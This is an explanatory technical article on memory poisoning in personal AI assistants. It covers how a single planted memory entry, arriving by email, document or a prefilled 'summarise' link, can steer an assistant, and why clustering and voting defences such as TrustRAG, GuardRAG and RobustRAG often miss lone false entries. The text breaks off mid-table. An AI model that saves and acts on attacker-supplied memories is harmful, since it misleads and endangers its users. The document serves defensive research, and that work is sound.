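# Limits of cross-passage consistency checks for personal assistant memory

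## Personal memory stores and the checks built for document collections

In AI security, a consistency check evaluates a stored text by how well it fits with other stored texts or with a language model's existing knowledge. Researchers built these checks mainly for systems that answer questions from large document collections, such as an encyclopedia or a company's files, where an attacker may insert false passages. Personal assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have a related weakness in their memory stores, which keep notes, facts and preferences about one user across conversations. An attacker who gets a false item into a memory store can influence the assistant long afterwards. The same checks would have little to compare in a store that holds only one sentence on a subject.

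### Answering from a document collection

The standard method is retrieval-augmented generation: the system looks up relevant text first, and a language model then answers from it. Much of the work happens before any question arrives. Software cuts the documents into passages, often a paragraph or so long, and an embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get lists that lie close together. When a user asks something, the same embedding model converts the question, and the software scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

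$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the question and $p$ is that of the passage. A score of 1 means the two embeddings point the same way, and a score near 0 means they are largely unrelated. The software keeps the $k$ passages with the highest scores (the "top k") as the retrieved set. The language model receives this set together with the question and writes its answer.

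This procedure does not test whether a passage is true. A passage that names the wrong head of a company is about as close to the question as one that names the right head. A plain top-k search also returns $k$ passages however poor the match, even when the collection cannot answer the question. Many systems refine the ranking. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists keyword matching, graphs that connect related items, and combinations of these with embeddings. These refinements make the retrieved passages more relevant, but not necessarily more reliable.

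### How an assistant writes its memory

The passages in a document collection exist before the system indexes them. An assistant writes its own store, out of whatever passes through its conversations. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put the process in two lines:

$$M' = M \cup W(U, M), \qquad y = G(U', R(U', M'))$$

The input of the current session, $U$, consists of the user's words and any document, web page or email that comes with them. The memory writer $W$ turns some of this into new entries and adds them to the store $M$. Each entry is one saved item, the counterpart of a passage. In a later session with new input $U'$, the retrieval step $R$ picks entries from the enlarged store and the model $G$ produces the answer $y$. The security problem is that $W$ processes both the user's own remarks and a stranger's email, and the original email is no longer available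 when $R$ retrieves the resulting entry, perhaps weeks later.

In some assistants, such as ChatGPT, the model writes memories itself, using a memory tool. In others, a separate program processes the conversation and decides what to keep. Mem0, a commercial memory layer for AI agents, works the second way, and its documentation page *Memory Evaluation* describes the steps. After the assistant replies, the software looks up existing entries related to the conversation, to avoid storing the same thing twice. A language model then extracts new facts in a single pass. The software drops any fact whose hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) matches one already in the store, computes embeddings for the rest, and links entries that mention the same names. A hash catches only exact copies, so catching reworded duplicates depends on the earlier lookup and the model.

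*MemSecBench* (2026) traced one case in which a Mem0 entry consisted of its text, a scope, timestamps and a vector of 1,536 numbers. To retrieve entries, Mem0 scores them by meaning, keywords and shared names, then combines the three scores to select the top k. When a fact changes, the current version keeps the old entry and adds the new one beside it. Mem0 says that a background feature named Dream later supersedes outdated facts, merges duplicates and keeps a record of every change.

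OpenClaw, a personal agent that can act on a user's files and accounts, stores its memory in text files, while Mem0 uses a database. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the agent appends running notes to a daily log and keeps long-term facts, preferences and decisions in a separate curated file. A search tool uses embeddings and keywords together to search all of these files.

Many deployed assistants skip the search and put the whole memory store into the prompt, according to *PersistBench* (2026). Assistants that do search can retrieve only one entry, which leaves a consistency check nothing to compare it with. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a study of flattery in models with memory, reported an average of 1.3 retrieved entries per query for Mem0, about 2.6 for a rival system, MemOS, and between 3.8 and 8.1 for another, Zep. Those figures come from the study's own science and moral test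 sets and depend heavily on settings. Mem0's benchmark software, for example, requests up to 200 entries by default.

Writing to the store also discards information that a later check could have used. If a user mentions choir practice in five conversations, deduplication may leave one entry, and the store loses whatever support the repetition gave the fact. It can also lose the record of whether the user acknowledged a claim. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the long-term stores of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, for proposals that the user had never acknowledged. Of those that reached the store, 86–100% appeared as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

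### What a check can compare an entry with

For a given entry or passage, a consistency check has three possible points of comparison:

- **near-copies**, other texts in the store or the retrieved set with almost the same content;
- **competing claims**, texts that answer the same question differently;
- **the model's prior knowledge**, meaning what the model can answer from training alone, with no retrieved text in front of it.

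Suppose an attacker wants a system that searches a large news archive to answer the question "who runs OpenAI?" with a false name. The archive holds many true passages on the subject, so a single planted passage may not reach the top k, or may appear there alongside several honest ones. The attacker therefore has a reason to plant a batch, and a check then has three signals to work with. The planted passages tend to be near-copies of each other because each has to resemble the question. Any honest passages in the retrieved set give a different name. The model also read about OpenAI during training and can name a chief executive unaided. Each signal is imperfect, because newspapers reprint agency copy, majorities can be wrong, and executives change jobs after a model's training ends.

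A question such as "What is my sister's email address?" may provide none of the evidence a consistency check needs. The store might contain only one entry with an address, so there would be no near-copies to find. If that address is false and the user never gave the assistant the real one, no other entry contradicts it. The model learned nothing about this sister in training, so from prior knowledge it should answer "I don't know" whether the stored address is true or false.

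The important distinctions are whether a fact is unique, meaning that only one entry in the store states it or bears on it, and whether the model could know it anyway. These do not exactly match the division between public and private. A document collection can contain a lone memo on an obscure supplier, and a memory store can contain a public fact, such as a museum's opening hours.

### An example store

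A small invented store shows the difference. It belongs to a user named Dana.

| No. | Entry | Saved | What the assistant was processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana is vegetarian. | 9 January | a chat with Dana |
| 2 | Dana's sister Maya lives in Leeds. | 20 January | a chat with Dana |
| 3 | Dana has choir practice on Tuesday evenings. | 3 February | a chat with Dana |
| 4 | Dana is allergic to penicillin. | 17 February | a chat with Dana |
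| 5 | Dana prefers short replies. | 2 March | a chat with Dana |
| 6 | Dana's dentist has moved to 14 Mill Lane. | 11 March | an email from the dental practice |
| 7 | Maya's email address is maya@post.example. | 24 March | an email from an attacker |
| 8 | Dana takes no calls after six on Tuesdays because of choir. | 7 April | a chat with Dana |

Entry 7 is the planted entry, which an attacker caused the assistant to save. The last column is for the reader, and an assistant might not keep such a record.

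Suppose Dana asks the assistant to send Maya some photographs, and $k$ is 3. The search will very likely return entry 7, which mentions Maya and an email address, and entry 2, which mentions Maya. The third result will be barely relevant. Entry 2 confirms that Dana has a sister named Maya, which makes the planted entry seem plausible, but it provides no evidence about the address. Dana's mailbox may well hold years of messages from Maya's real account, but a check that compares entries only with each other and with the model's knowledge does not use those messages.

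Dana's choir practice, by contrast, has corroboration, which is independent support for a claim from a second entry or source. Entries 3 and 8 came from separate conversations and agree that practice is on Tuesday evenings, and Dana's calendar presumably has a matching weekly appointment. If an attacker planted an entry that moved choir to Thursdays, a check could compare it with the two older entries. Some personal facts can therefore be corroborated, and a check that uses this support is worth having for them.

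Entry 6 is true and useful, but it matches entry 7 on all three points of comparison. Neither has a near-copy or a rival, and the model's training contains nothing about either. Both also arrived by the same route. A rule that uses only these three comparisons must therefore give both entries the same verdict. If it keeps both, Dana's photographs go to the attacker. If it rejects both, Dana goes to the dentist's old premises, and the rule might also reject the penicillin allergy in entry 4, which is equally isolated.

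### How often personal facts stand alone

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often entries in real memory stores repeat, update or contradict one another.

The closest evidence comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which drew 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from the donated data of 80 users. Of these users, 65 had entries, with an average of about 32 each. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without a detectable request from the user. Just over half recorded something about the user's state of mind, most often a wish or a goal. A model could hardly have learned this in training, so it can't check a large part of such a store against prior knowledge. A few entries seemed to have no basis in anything the user had typed, and some of these probably came from uploaded files, which would mean that real stores also take in material from documents.

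In the study, an average of 47% of the words in an entry also occur in the message that triggered it, and 84% occur somewhere in the user's whole history. An increase would be expected even if each user had stated each fact only once, because a longer text contains more words of every kind, so the increase alone doesn't show that users repeat facts.

Other work on real users had different aims. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined ChatGPT logs and saved memories for risks to health privacy. *MemUse* (2026) followed 40 people through 1,872 sessions over four months to find out whether an assistant's replies actually draw on what it has stored. (Mostly they did not. The same system answered 78.8% of the test items when asked directly and referred to the facts in conversation 7.9% of the time.)

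Benchmarks with invented users contain updates and contradictions, but their designers chose how many, so we can't use their figures to estimate the rate in Dana's store. Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DyadMem*, built 50,961 sessions of dialogue, and in 20,590 of them, about 40%, the reference record replaces or ends at least one earlier entry. The plans from which they generated the dialogues specified what kinds of change should happen and when. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, gave 20 synthetic users 14,948 facts to remember and let preferences change according to probabilistic rules. In Memora, the benchmark of *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a simulator decides when each fact appears, changes or lapses. LongMemEval, on which many memory companies report scores, reserves one of its five question types for updated or contradictory information, as *Hindsight is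 20/20* (2025) explains, but that share reflects what its designers chose to test.

Routines like choir practice are the clearest example of personal facts that recur. In the user histories of *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026), routines are more common for some users than for others, so even an accurate average would be a poor estimate for any one person.

The benchmarks are more informative about how memory software handles repetition and change, and their results are discouraging for consistency checks. Chen and colleagues tested six systems on updates. On their shorter dataset, five of the six missed more than half of the required updates, and the best, MemOS, got 62% right. Often the system had never stored the original fact, so it had nothing to update. Tao and colleagues found a similar problem with 20 language models. The open-weight models captured on average 15% of the facts worth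 saving and the proprietary ones 18%. The median finished store held about 75 entries, compared with roughly 324 in the reference version. A user may have stated a fact three times, or corrected it, and the store may still contain one entry on the subject or none, which leaves a consistency check nothing to compare.

I would guess that contact details, account numbers and one-off arrangements usually appear in only one passage, and that this is less common for routines and long projects.

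### Attacks that plant a single entry

An attacker can create entry 7 without Dana's password by sending a message whose content the assistant saves to memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested this route on a simulated office assistant that handles email and calendar invitations. The researchers built the assistant on five memory designs (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) and ran each with four language models (GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small Llama 3.1 8B). Before each attack, the store contained what the assistant had saved from a simulated five-day working week, with nothing malicious in it. They ran 16 scenarios, five times each. Each scenario had one malicious message and a later, innocent request from the user that might lead the assistant to use the resulting entry. Their example is close to Dana's case.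 An email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant later writes to the new address.

With no defence in place, the malicious content got into memory in about 98% of trials. Only Mem0 and ExpeL fell short of 100%, because they rewrite incoming text before saving it and sometimes lose the payload. Retrieval averaged around 94% with the GPT and DeepSeek models, but dropped as low as 57% with Gemini and 65% with Llama for the two rewriting designs. Activation, where the assistant's behaviour changed as the attacker wanted, averaged about 60%. ExpeL was the most resistant, with activation rates of 28–63% depending on the model. It stores past courses of action as examples, and Torres and colleagues think that a model relies less on an example than on a stated fact.

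These results come from a simulated week of office work, with the cheaper models of 2026 and one that was already old by then, and the attackers faced no resistance. Each scenario used only one planted message, which matters for consistency checks because the attackers did not have to flood the store. A check could still find a conflict in some scenarios, since a claim that an address has changed may be stored alongside the old address. In motivating a defence that weighs an entry's origin, Torres and colleagues remark that a consensus-based check does not suit a memory made of facts.

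Pulipaka and colleagues reached similar injection rates with documents in place of emails. They made 700 pairs, each combining a false memory about the user with a text from one of 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings and code. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. But models differed widely, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the false memory from only 15 of the 200 pairs aimed at the assistant's actions. In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) studied how long a planted entry lasts. A single email put a dormant instruction into the memory store of a simulated email assistant, and the instruction could still take effect after 100 harmless sessions. Across four memory designs, the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attacker got the desired action) reached up to 85% with GPT-5-mini and 100% with Gemini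 3.1 Pro. These rates reflect a determined attacker, because the attackers in the study refined their messages automatically against a copy of the assistant.

The known attempts outside the laboratory have been more commercial than criminal. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported finding 50 distinct prompts that tried to write to an AI assistant's memory in 60 days of links from email traffic. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Most were behind a button offering to summarise a web page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company favourably. The companies were real businesses, including health and finance sites, and ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available.

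Microsoft counted attempts to store entries in assistants' memory, but how many succeeded is unknown. The researchers say that the effect varied between assistants and over time as protections changed. Most of the attempts were to store an endorsement, such as a claim that a certain site is a trusted source on cryptocurrency. Few people have told their assistant whom they trust on cryptocurrency, so such an entry, once saved, would usually be the only one on its subject.

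## Clustering entries by similarity

One kind of consistency check looks for near-copies by grouping retrieved passages with similar embeddings into clusters and removing any cluster that looks suspiciously tight. This works well against an attacker who plants several passages for the same question. It is much less effective when the attacker plants only one, because that passage may have no near-copies in the retrieved set.

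### Why planted passages resemble one another

Passages planted for one question have two things in common: they all resemble the question, and they all assert the same false answer.

Resembling the question matters less than one might expect. If two passages each have a cosine similarity of $s$ with the question, the angle between them is at most twice the angle between either one and the question. That gives a lower bound on their similarity to each other:

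$$\text{sim}(p_1,p_2)\ge 2s^2-1$$

The bound is 0.62 for $s=0.9$ and only 0.28 for $s=0.8$. The same bound applies to honest passages that match the question equally well, so it can't separate them from planted ones.

The rest of the closeness comes from the shared claim and from how attackers write the passages. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *TrustRAG* that one language model usually writes all the versions from the same request, so they share phrasing as well as content. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *GuardRAG* in 900 cases across three attacks and three question sets. In 896 of them, the planted passages were closer on average to each other than to the honest passages. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on Wikipedia, the average distance between planted passages was 0.35 under the basic version of the PoisonedRAG attack, against 0.65 between honest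 ones (cosines of roughly 0.94 and 0.79).

All of these measurements need at least two planted passages. A single one has no distance to its fellows.

### TrustRAG's first stage

Zhou and colleagues' TrustRAG filters the retrieved set in two stages. The first stage uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with the number of clusters, k, set to two. (This k is unrelated to the size of the retrieved set.) The algorithm starts with two provisional centres and assigns each passage to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its passages and repeats both steps until no passage changes clusters.

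In a later workshop version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues explain that they chose two clusters because planted passages should form one dense cluster and honest ones a looser one, and a third would only split the honest passages. But K-means set to two clusters will divide the passages even if all five are honest, and one group will usually be tighter than the other.

A second test therefore looks at the wording inside a cluster. ROUGE-L, a score that researchers devised for comparing summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $|X|$ and $|Y|$ words, the evenly weighted score is

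$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{|X|+|Y|}$$

"Dana prefers short replies" and "Dana likes short replies" share three words in order, so their ROUGE-L score is 6/8, or 0.75. Pairs of planted passages tend to score high, while a planted passage paired with an honest one scores low. TrustRAG discards a cluster if its members closely resemble one another, with thresholds of 0.25 for ROUGE-L and 0.85 for cosine similarity. Moderate changes to either threshold barely changed the results.

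The wording test protects honest passages but also lets a lone planted passage through. Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose this tradeoff. When a cluster contains one planted passage among honest ones, stage one keeps the whole cluster, and stage two then checks the planted passage, partly by comparing it with the model's own knowledge.

### Results with one planted passage

Zhou and colleagues tested stage one on its own against three attacks that each planted a single passage. PoisonedRAG uses a passage written for one question. Their prompt injection attack uses a passage tuned to match expected questions, and adversarial decoding produces a passage that is tuned but still readable. The table gives attack success rates on HotpotQA with no defence and after stage one.

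| Attack | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 68% → 54% | 81% → 47% | 48% → 46% |
| Prompt injection | 49% → 51% | 95% → 61% | 37% → 37% |
| Adversarial decoding | 72% → 72% | 59% → 59% | 40% → 44% |

Stage one changed little or nothing in six of the nine cases. With both stages running, the Mistral figures fell to 13%, 9% and 12%, so stage two provided nearly all the protection for Mistral.

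The two large drops with Llama are harder to explain. Zhou and colleagues also measured how well stage one detects planted passages, using F1, which combines the share of planted passages caught with the share of removals that were correct. With one planted passage in a retrieved set of five, F1 was between 2 and 10 out of 100, depending on the dataset and the embedding model. A filter that almost never finds the planted passage should not cut attack success by 34 points, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain why it did.

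With a second planted passage, F1 rises to between 67 and 90. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, stage one reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate against Llama from 73% to 50% when there was one planted passage, and from 93% to 2% when there were two.

Dropping the wording test raises F1 for a lone planted passage to between 17 and 36, but the filter then discards about half of the honest passages, because K-means has nothing real to separate and removes a group more or less at random. Even with the wording test, stage one discards 12–33% of honest passages when there is no attack. These losses matter less in an encyclopedia, where another passage often gives the same answer, than in a memory store that holds only one entry on penicillin.

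### Two other rules for removing clusters

*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this loss of honest text. The system clusters the collection before retrieval and measures how close each passage lies to the centre of its cluster. A passage that lies too close counts as suspicious (the tested thresholds were cosines of 0.86 and 0.90), but the system removes it only if it also fails a second test. In that test, a language model extracts the people, things and relations that the passage mentions and compares them with those in ten documents that the researchers had checked by hand.

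A passage alone in its cluster is the centre, so its similarity to the centre is exactly 1 and the centre test flags it at every threshold, whether it is true or false. Two passages in a cluster are equally close to the centre (assuming embeddings of equal length), so the test can't separate an honest one from a planted one. In both cases, the decision depends on the comparison with checked documents.

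Comparing how densely entries are connected would probably work poorly for a memory store. Si and colleagues found that correct documents produce denser networks of relations than planted ones. But a memory entry such as "Maya's email address is maya@post.example" contains only two things and one relation, so its network is sparse whether or not the address is right.

SeCon-RAG performed well, but much of that performance came from its later conflict filter. When Si and colleagues switched that filter off in their heaviest attack setting, attack success with Mistral rose to 56% on HotpotQA and 47% on Natural Questions. They also report a "clustering only" version, but the conflict filter seems to have stayed on, so its low attack success rates don't measure the effect of clustering alone.

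GuardRAG, the system of Jiao and colleagues, limits the damage with a minimum size. It works in four steps:

1. It retrieves ten passages where an ordinary system would retrieve five, and where two have a cosine of 0.98 or more it keeps only the higher-ranked one.
2. It finds each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and places a threshold in the middle of the largest gap. If the threshold exceeds 0.702, GuardRAG does no clustering for that question.
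3. It starts with every passage separate and keeps merging the two closest groups until the average distance between the remaining groups exceeds the threshold.
4. Among clusters of three or more, it removes the one that scores highest on relevance to the question, size and tightness. If no cluster is that large, it removes nothing.

One or two planted passages can never qualify for removal on their own. The check removes them only if they happen to fall into a cluster with legitimate passages, which it then removes too. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may be too weak to use when the system retrieves few planted passages, and their main results start at three planted passages.

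The final step also has no minimum score. Whenever there is a cluster of three or more passages, GuardRAG removes one cluster, even if nothing in it was planted. Jiao and colleagues describe a question about which county the town of Macungie, Pennsylvania, belongs to. Five planted passages and four legitimate ones were in the same cluster, and GuardRAG removed all nine, leaving a page of apartment listings. The model still gave the right county, presumably because it had learned it in training. It would not have learned the answer to a question about Dana's sister that way.

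### The example store

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to send Maya some photographs, and it retrieves three entries: entry 7 (the false email address), entry 2 (Maya lives in Leeds) and, as a weak third match, entry 6 (the dentist's new premises). K-means has to split them into a pair and a single entry.

The two entries about Maya would probably form the pair. They are five and six words long, and they share one word if "Maya's" and "Maya" count as the same. That gives a ROUGE-L score of 2/11, or 0.18, which is below 0.25, so TrustRAG keeps both. If K-means puts entry 7 on its own instead, there is no pair to score. The paper gives no explicit rule for a cluster of one, but only keeping it fits the stated aim of leaving lone passages for stage two, so the false address gets through in that case too.

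With entries this short, the result of the wording test can also depend on how software splits the text. Some common software splits "Maya's" into "maya" and "s" and breaks the email address at its punctuation. The two entries then share "s" and "maya" in the same order, which raises their score to 4/15, or 0.27, just above the threshold. Zhou and colleagues chose that threshold for passages from encyclopedias and web pages, where a stray letter hardly affects the score.

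Now suppose that Dana has asked for short replies in four separate conversations, and that the assistant has saved each request:

- Dana prefers short replies.
- Dana likes short replies.
- Dana wants brief replies.
- Dana prefers replies to be short.

Dana asks for a summary "the way I like it". This time the retrieved set has five entries, the four above and entry 1 (Dana is vegetarian). Suppose any two of the four have a cosine similarity of 0.92, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.55 with entry 1. For embeddings of length 1, distance is $\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$, so the four are 0.40 from one another and 0.95 from entry 1.

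If K-means starts with one preference and entry 1 as its centres, the other three preferences join the first one's cluster, and the next round changes nothing. ROUGE-L scores between pairs of the four preferences range from 0.40 to 0.75. These scores and the cosine similarities are all above TrustRAG's thresholds, so stage one removes all four entries and the model receives only the fact that Dana is vegetarian.

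GuardRAG fails in the same way. No pair reaches a similarity of 0.98, so its duplicate removal deletes nothing. The largest gap in the nearest-neighbour distances runs from 0.40 to 0.95, which puts the threshold at about 0.67, under the cap. The four preferences therefore form one cluster without entry 1, and GuardRAG removes that cluster, the only one large enough to qualify. SeCon-RAG's centre test also flags all four preferences, because each has a cosine of about 0.97 with their common centre.

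| Rule | The lone false address | The true preference, stated four times |
|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, stage one | keeps it | removes all four entries |
| SeCon-RAG | flags it if it is alone in its cluster; the checked documents decide | flags all four; the checked documents decide |
| GuardRAG | keeps it | removes all four entries |

The numbers are invented, but Jiao and colleagues found the same error in a real test. They filled the retrieved set with paraphrases of correct passages and planted nothing. GuardRAG removed 36% of the honest passages, and accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% on the original passages. Near-copies written for a single question are unusual enough in a document collection to be suspicious, but near-copies in a memory store may simply be about what the user cares about most.

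### What deduplication changes

If the memory software merges repeated facts as it saves them, as Mem0 tries to do, Dana's four requests produce only one entry. Clustering then no longer deletes the preference, because there is no tight cluster to remove.

Merging duplicate entries at writing time removes true alarms as well as false ones. If five emails give the same false address for Maya, the store may end up with only one entry, and the repetition that would have exposed the attack is lost.

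Merging at reading time has the same problem. GuardRAG's duplicate removal handled near-identical copies of correct passages without losing accuracy, but none of the paraphrases reached its similarity threshold of 0.98. A lower threshold would remove more paraphrases, but it would also remove planted passages, whose average similarity on HotpotQA was about 0.94. Any batch reduced to one or two passages would then be too small for GuardRAG to prune.

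A store could avoid the loss by merging the text and keeping a record of when and where each statement arrived. That record would distinguish four requests in four chats with Dana from five emails sent by one stranger. But the evidence would then be the record, and the similarity of the texts would add little to it.

Other memory maintenance can also affect which entries are left to compare. Lin and colleagues warn that rules which keep entries because they are recent or often used may preserve planted entries and discard legitimate ones. Planted content can also spread to other entries. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through agent memory, counts sessions in which planted content comes back from the original entry separately from those in which it comes back from other entries. If an assistant copied Maya's false address into three later summaries, clustering would then find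 a group, but it would look just like a preference that Dana had repeated.

A larger store doesn't solve the problem by itself. *MemPoison* (2026) tested Mem0 and another memory system, MemGPT, with up to 500 background records, chosen to exclude near-duplicates and other very similar records. Adding records diluted the planted content, but the overall corruption rate was still 39–44% with 500 of them. The extra records were about other things, so a cluster check would have had little to compare with the planted content.

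### Repeated planting and shared stores

Clustering is still worth running when an attacker has to repeat a claim and the store keeps the repetitions. Jiao and colleagues measured its effect separately on HotpotQA, using three planted passages and the older model Llama-2-13B. With five passages retrieved in both cases, clustering and pruning cut attack success from 76% to 8%. Attackers can weaken this protection by varying their wording. When they did so using feedback from GuardRAG itself, 23% of attacks succeeded.

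A personal store can also meet these conditions. Microsoft found buttons that try to save an endorsement of a company to the assistant's memory, and each click could add a new entry. If the memory software doesn't merge these entries, ten nearly identical endorsements of one cryptocurrency site would form an obvious cluster.

Shared stores suit the method better. Suppose forty employees share an assistant's memory, and several have noted a supplier's bank details over the years. Their notes will differ in wording and detail. An attacker who wants to outweigh them has to plant several entries, which will probably be more alike than the honest ones. An ineffective check also risks more harm in a shared store, because one successful attack reaches everyone who asks.

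Organisations also produce legitimate near-copies, such as forwarded notices, standard forms and minutes that repeat last month's decisions. The paraphrase test suggests that automatic deletion would be harmful in these cases, and it would be safer to hold back a cluster of very similar entries until someone has checked where they came from.

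## Voting among separately read entries

Clustering checks look for near-copies, so they miss a lone planted passage, but other passages may still outvote it. In a voting system, the language model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, and software then combines the answers. If one of ten passages is false, it affects only one of the ten answers. Voting is therefore a better defence than clustering against a single planted passage, as long as several genuine passages answer the same question. If none do, the outcome depends on how the system treats passages that contain no answer.

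### RobustRAG

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) introduced this approach with a system called RobustRAG. An ordinary system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single planted passage can change how the model uses the others. RobustRAG divides the passages into groups, by default one passage each, and asks the model the question once per group. It instructs the model to abstain, by replying "I don't know", if the text contains nothing relevant.

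For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG counts votes. Suppose nine genuine passages produce seven votes for A and two for B, and an attacker plants one more. B can reach three votes at most, so A wins whatever the planted passage contains. This kind of reasoning gives the system a certificate, a proved limit on what an attacker can achieve with a given number of passages.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Leeds" and "she lives in Leeds" are different strings. RobustRAG's keyword method deals with this in three steps:

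1. It extracts keywords and short phrases from every answer that isn't an abstention, and counts each keyword once per answer.
2. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold $\mu=\min(\alpha n,\beta)$, where $n$ is the number of answers that aren't abstentions.
3. It gives the model only the surviving keywords, without the passages, and asks for a final answer.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on ten passages per question from Google Search, with one planted passage. They could certify 69–71% of multiple-choice news questions, meaning that no single planted passage could make the answer wrong. For short free-text answers, they could certify 26–38%. Real attacks did much less damage than the certificates allow for. On RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, prompt injection succeeded 97% of the time against an undefended Llama-2 model and 12% against the keyword method. With five planted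 passages out of ten, they could not certify any answers.

The threshold matters most when few passages answer. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\beta$ to 3, and they scale the threshold with $n$ so that the filter doesn't remove every keyword. If only one passage answers, the threshold is 0.2 and all of that passage's keywords survive. A keyword that appears in a single answer survives whenever five or fewer passages answer.

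Suppose Dana asks for Maya's email address, and the search again returns entries 7, 2 and 6. Only entry 7 contains an address for Maya, so the model abstains on the other two and RobustRAG returns the false address.

A second version of RobustRAG combines the separate readings one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It leaves out passages that are almost certain to produce an abstention, then adds up the probabilities of each possible next token across the remaining readings. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a set margin, the system uses the leading token. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would choose without any retrieved text.

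The margin is 0 for short answers and either 1 or 4 for biographies. With a margin of 0, a lone passage determines the whole answer. A lone passage has no influence when the margin is 1 or 4, because the probabilities from a single reading add up to 1 and the leading token can never be ahead by more than 1. The model then answers from its training.

Xiang and colleagues consider the problem meaningful only when useful honest passages outnumber planted ones, because otherwise even a person could not answer accurately from the passages alone.

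### Later voting systems

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) replaced keyword counts with a search for contradictions. The model again answers from each passage separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. In a test with GPT-4o-mini on RealtimeQA, the attacker replaced the top-ranked of ten passages with an injected instruction. Accuracy fell from 77% to 49% without a defence, and from 76% to 70% with ReliabilityRAG.

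In their experiments, Shen and colleagues remove passages that lead to "I don't know" before looking for contradictions. If only one entry yields an answer, no other entry remains that could contradict it.

The preference for high ranks makes sense in web search, because search companies have worked for decades to make the top positions hard to manipulate. Similarity ranking in a personal memory store has no such protection. Entry 7 would probably rank first for a question about Maya's email address just because it is about that address.

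Shen and colleagues also propose a version for larger sets that draws passages at random but favours high ranks. With their settings (50 passages, 20 rounds and two draws per round), the top-ranked passage has a 19% chance of appearing in each round and a 99% chance of appearing at least once. If only that passage contains an answer and the system discards abstentions, its answer almost always wins.

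*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated model calls by comparing embeddings. The system forms subsets of the retrieved passages and selects one that is close to more than half of the others. Its guarantee holds only if more than half of the subsets contain no planted passages. With eight passages and subsets of three, the default in the paper's tests, one planted passage leaves 35 of the 56 subsets clean, but two leave only 20. In the main tests, the attack success rate stayed at or below 9% across six models.

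In that arrangement, a planted passage appears in 21 of the 56 subsets, so most subsets omit it. A true passage that no other passage supports also appears in 21, so most subsets omit it too.

*RAGSentinel* (2026) removes passages whose internal representations look like outliers, and its certificate also assumes an honest majority. A personal memory store will usually meet that assumption. Seven of Dana's eight entries are honest, but none of the seven gives an address for Maya.

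### SMSR: voting over random samples of memory

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) adapted voting to a memory store that an assistant keeps adding to. The test assistant, which uses Claude Haiku 4.5, answers employees' questions about a fictional company's policies, such as spending limits, data retention and account lockouts. There are 15 scenarios, each with a correct answer and a false one that the attacker wants employees to receive. The store starts with 10 or 20 genuine entries, and the attacker adds false ones written as plausible policy updates.

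SMSR also signs entries at the time of writing, which blocks anyone who inserts text directly into the database. An attacker who gets the assistant itself to save a false entry will receive a valid signature, and the voting stage is there to deal with such entries. It works as follows:

1. The system retrieves the $m$ entries most similar to the question. These are the candidates.
2. It draws $k$ of them at random, with every candidate equally likely, and the model answers from that sample.
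3. It repeats the draw and the answer several times. Sharma used five runs with $k=5$.
4. A language model acting as judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. SMSR returns the first answer that has the most common label.

Without a defence, a single planted entry succeeded in 93–100% of the scenarios.

### How the bound works

Random sampling limits how often a planted entry reaches the model. Of the $\binom{m}{k}$ possible samples, $\binom{m-1}{k}$ leave out one particular entry. The chance that a sample contains it is therefore

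$$q=1-\frac{\binom{m-1}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}=\frac{k}{m}$$

Sharma then assumes the worst, which is that the model gives the false answer every time the planted entry is in the sample. To win a majority of five runs, the entry has to be in at least three samples. The draws are independent, so the chance of that is

$$\delta=\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}q^i(1-q)^{5-i}$$

With 20 candidates and samples of five, $q$ is 1/4. The chances of exactly three, four and five samples containing the entry are 8.8%, 1.5% and 0.1%, which add up to a bound of 10.4%. With 11 candidates, $q$ is 5/11 and the bound rises to 41.5%.

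If the attacker plants $t$ entries, $\binom{m-1}{k}$ becomes $\binom{m-t}{k}$, and the bound rises quickly. The table compares the bound with the attack success rates that Sharma measured over 450 trials per row.

| Planted entries | Candidates | Chance that a sample contains at least one | Bound | Measured |
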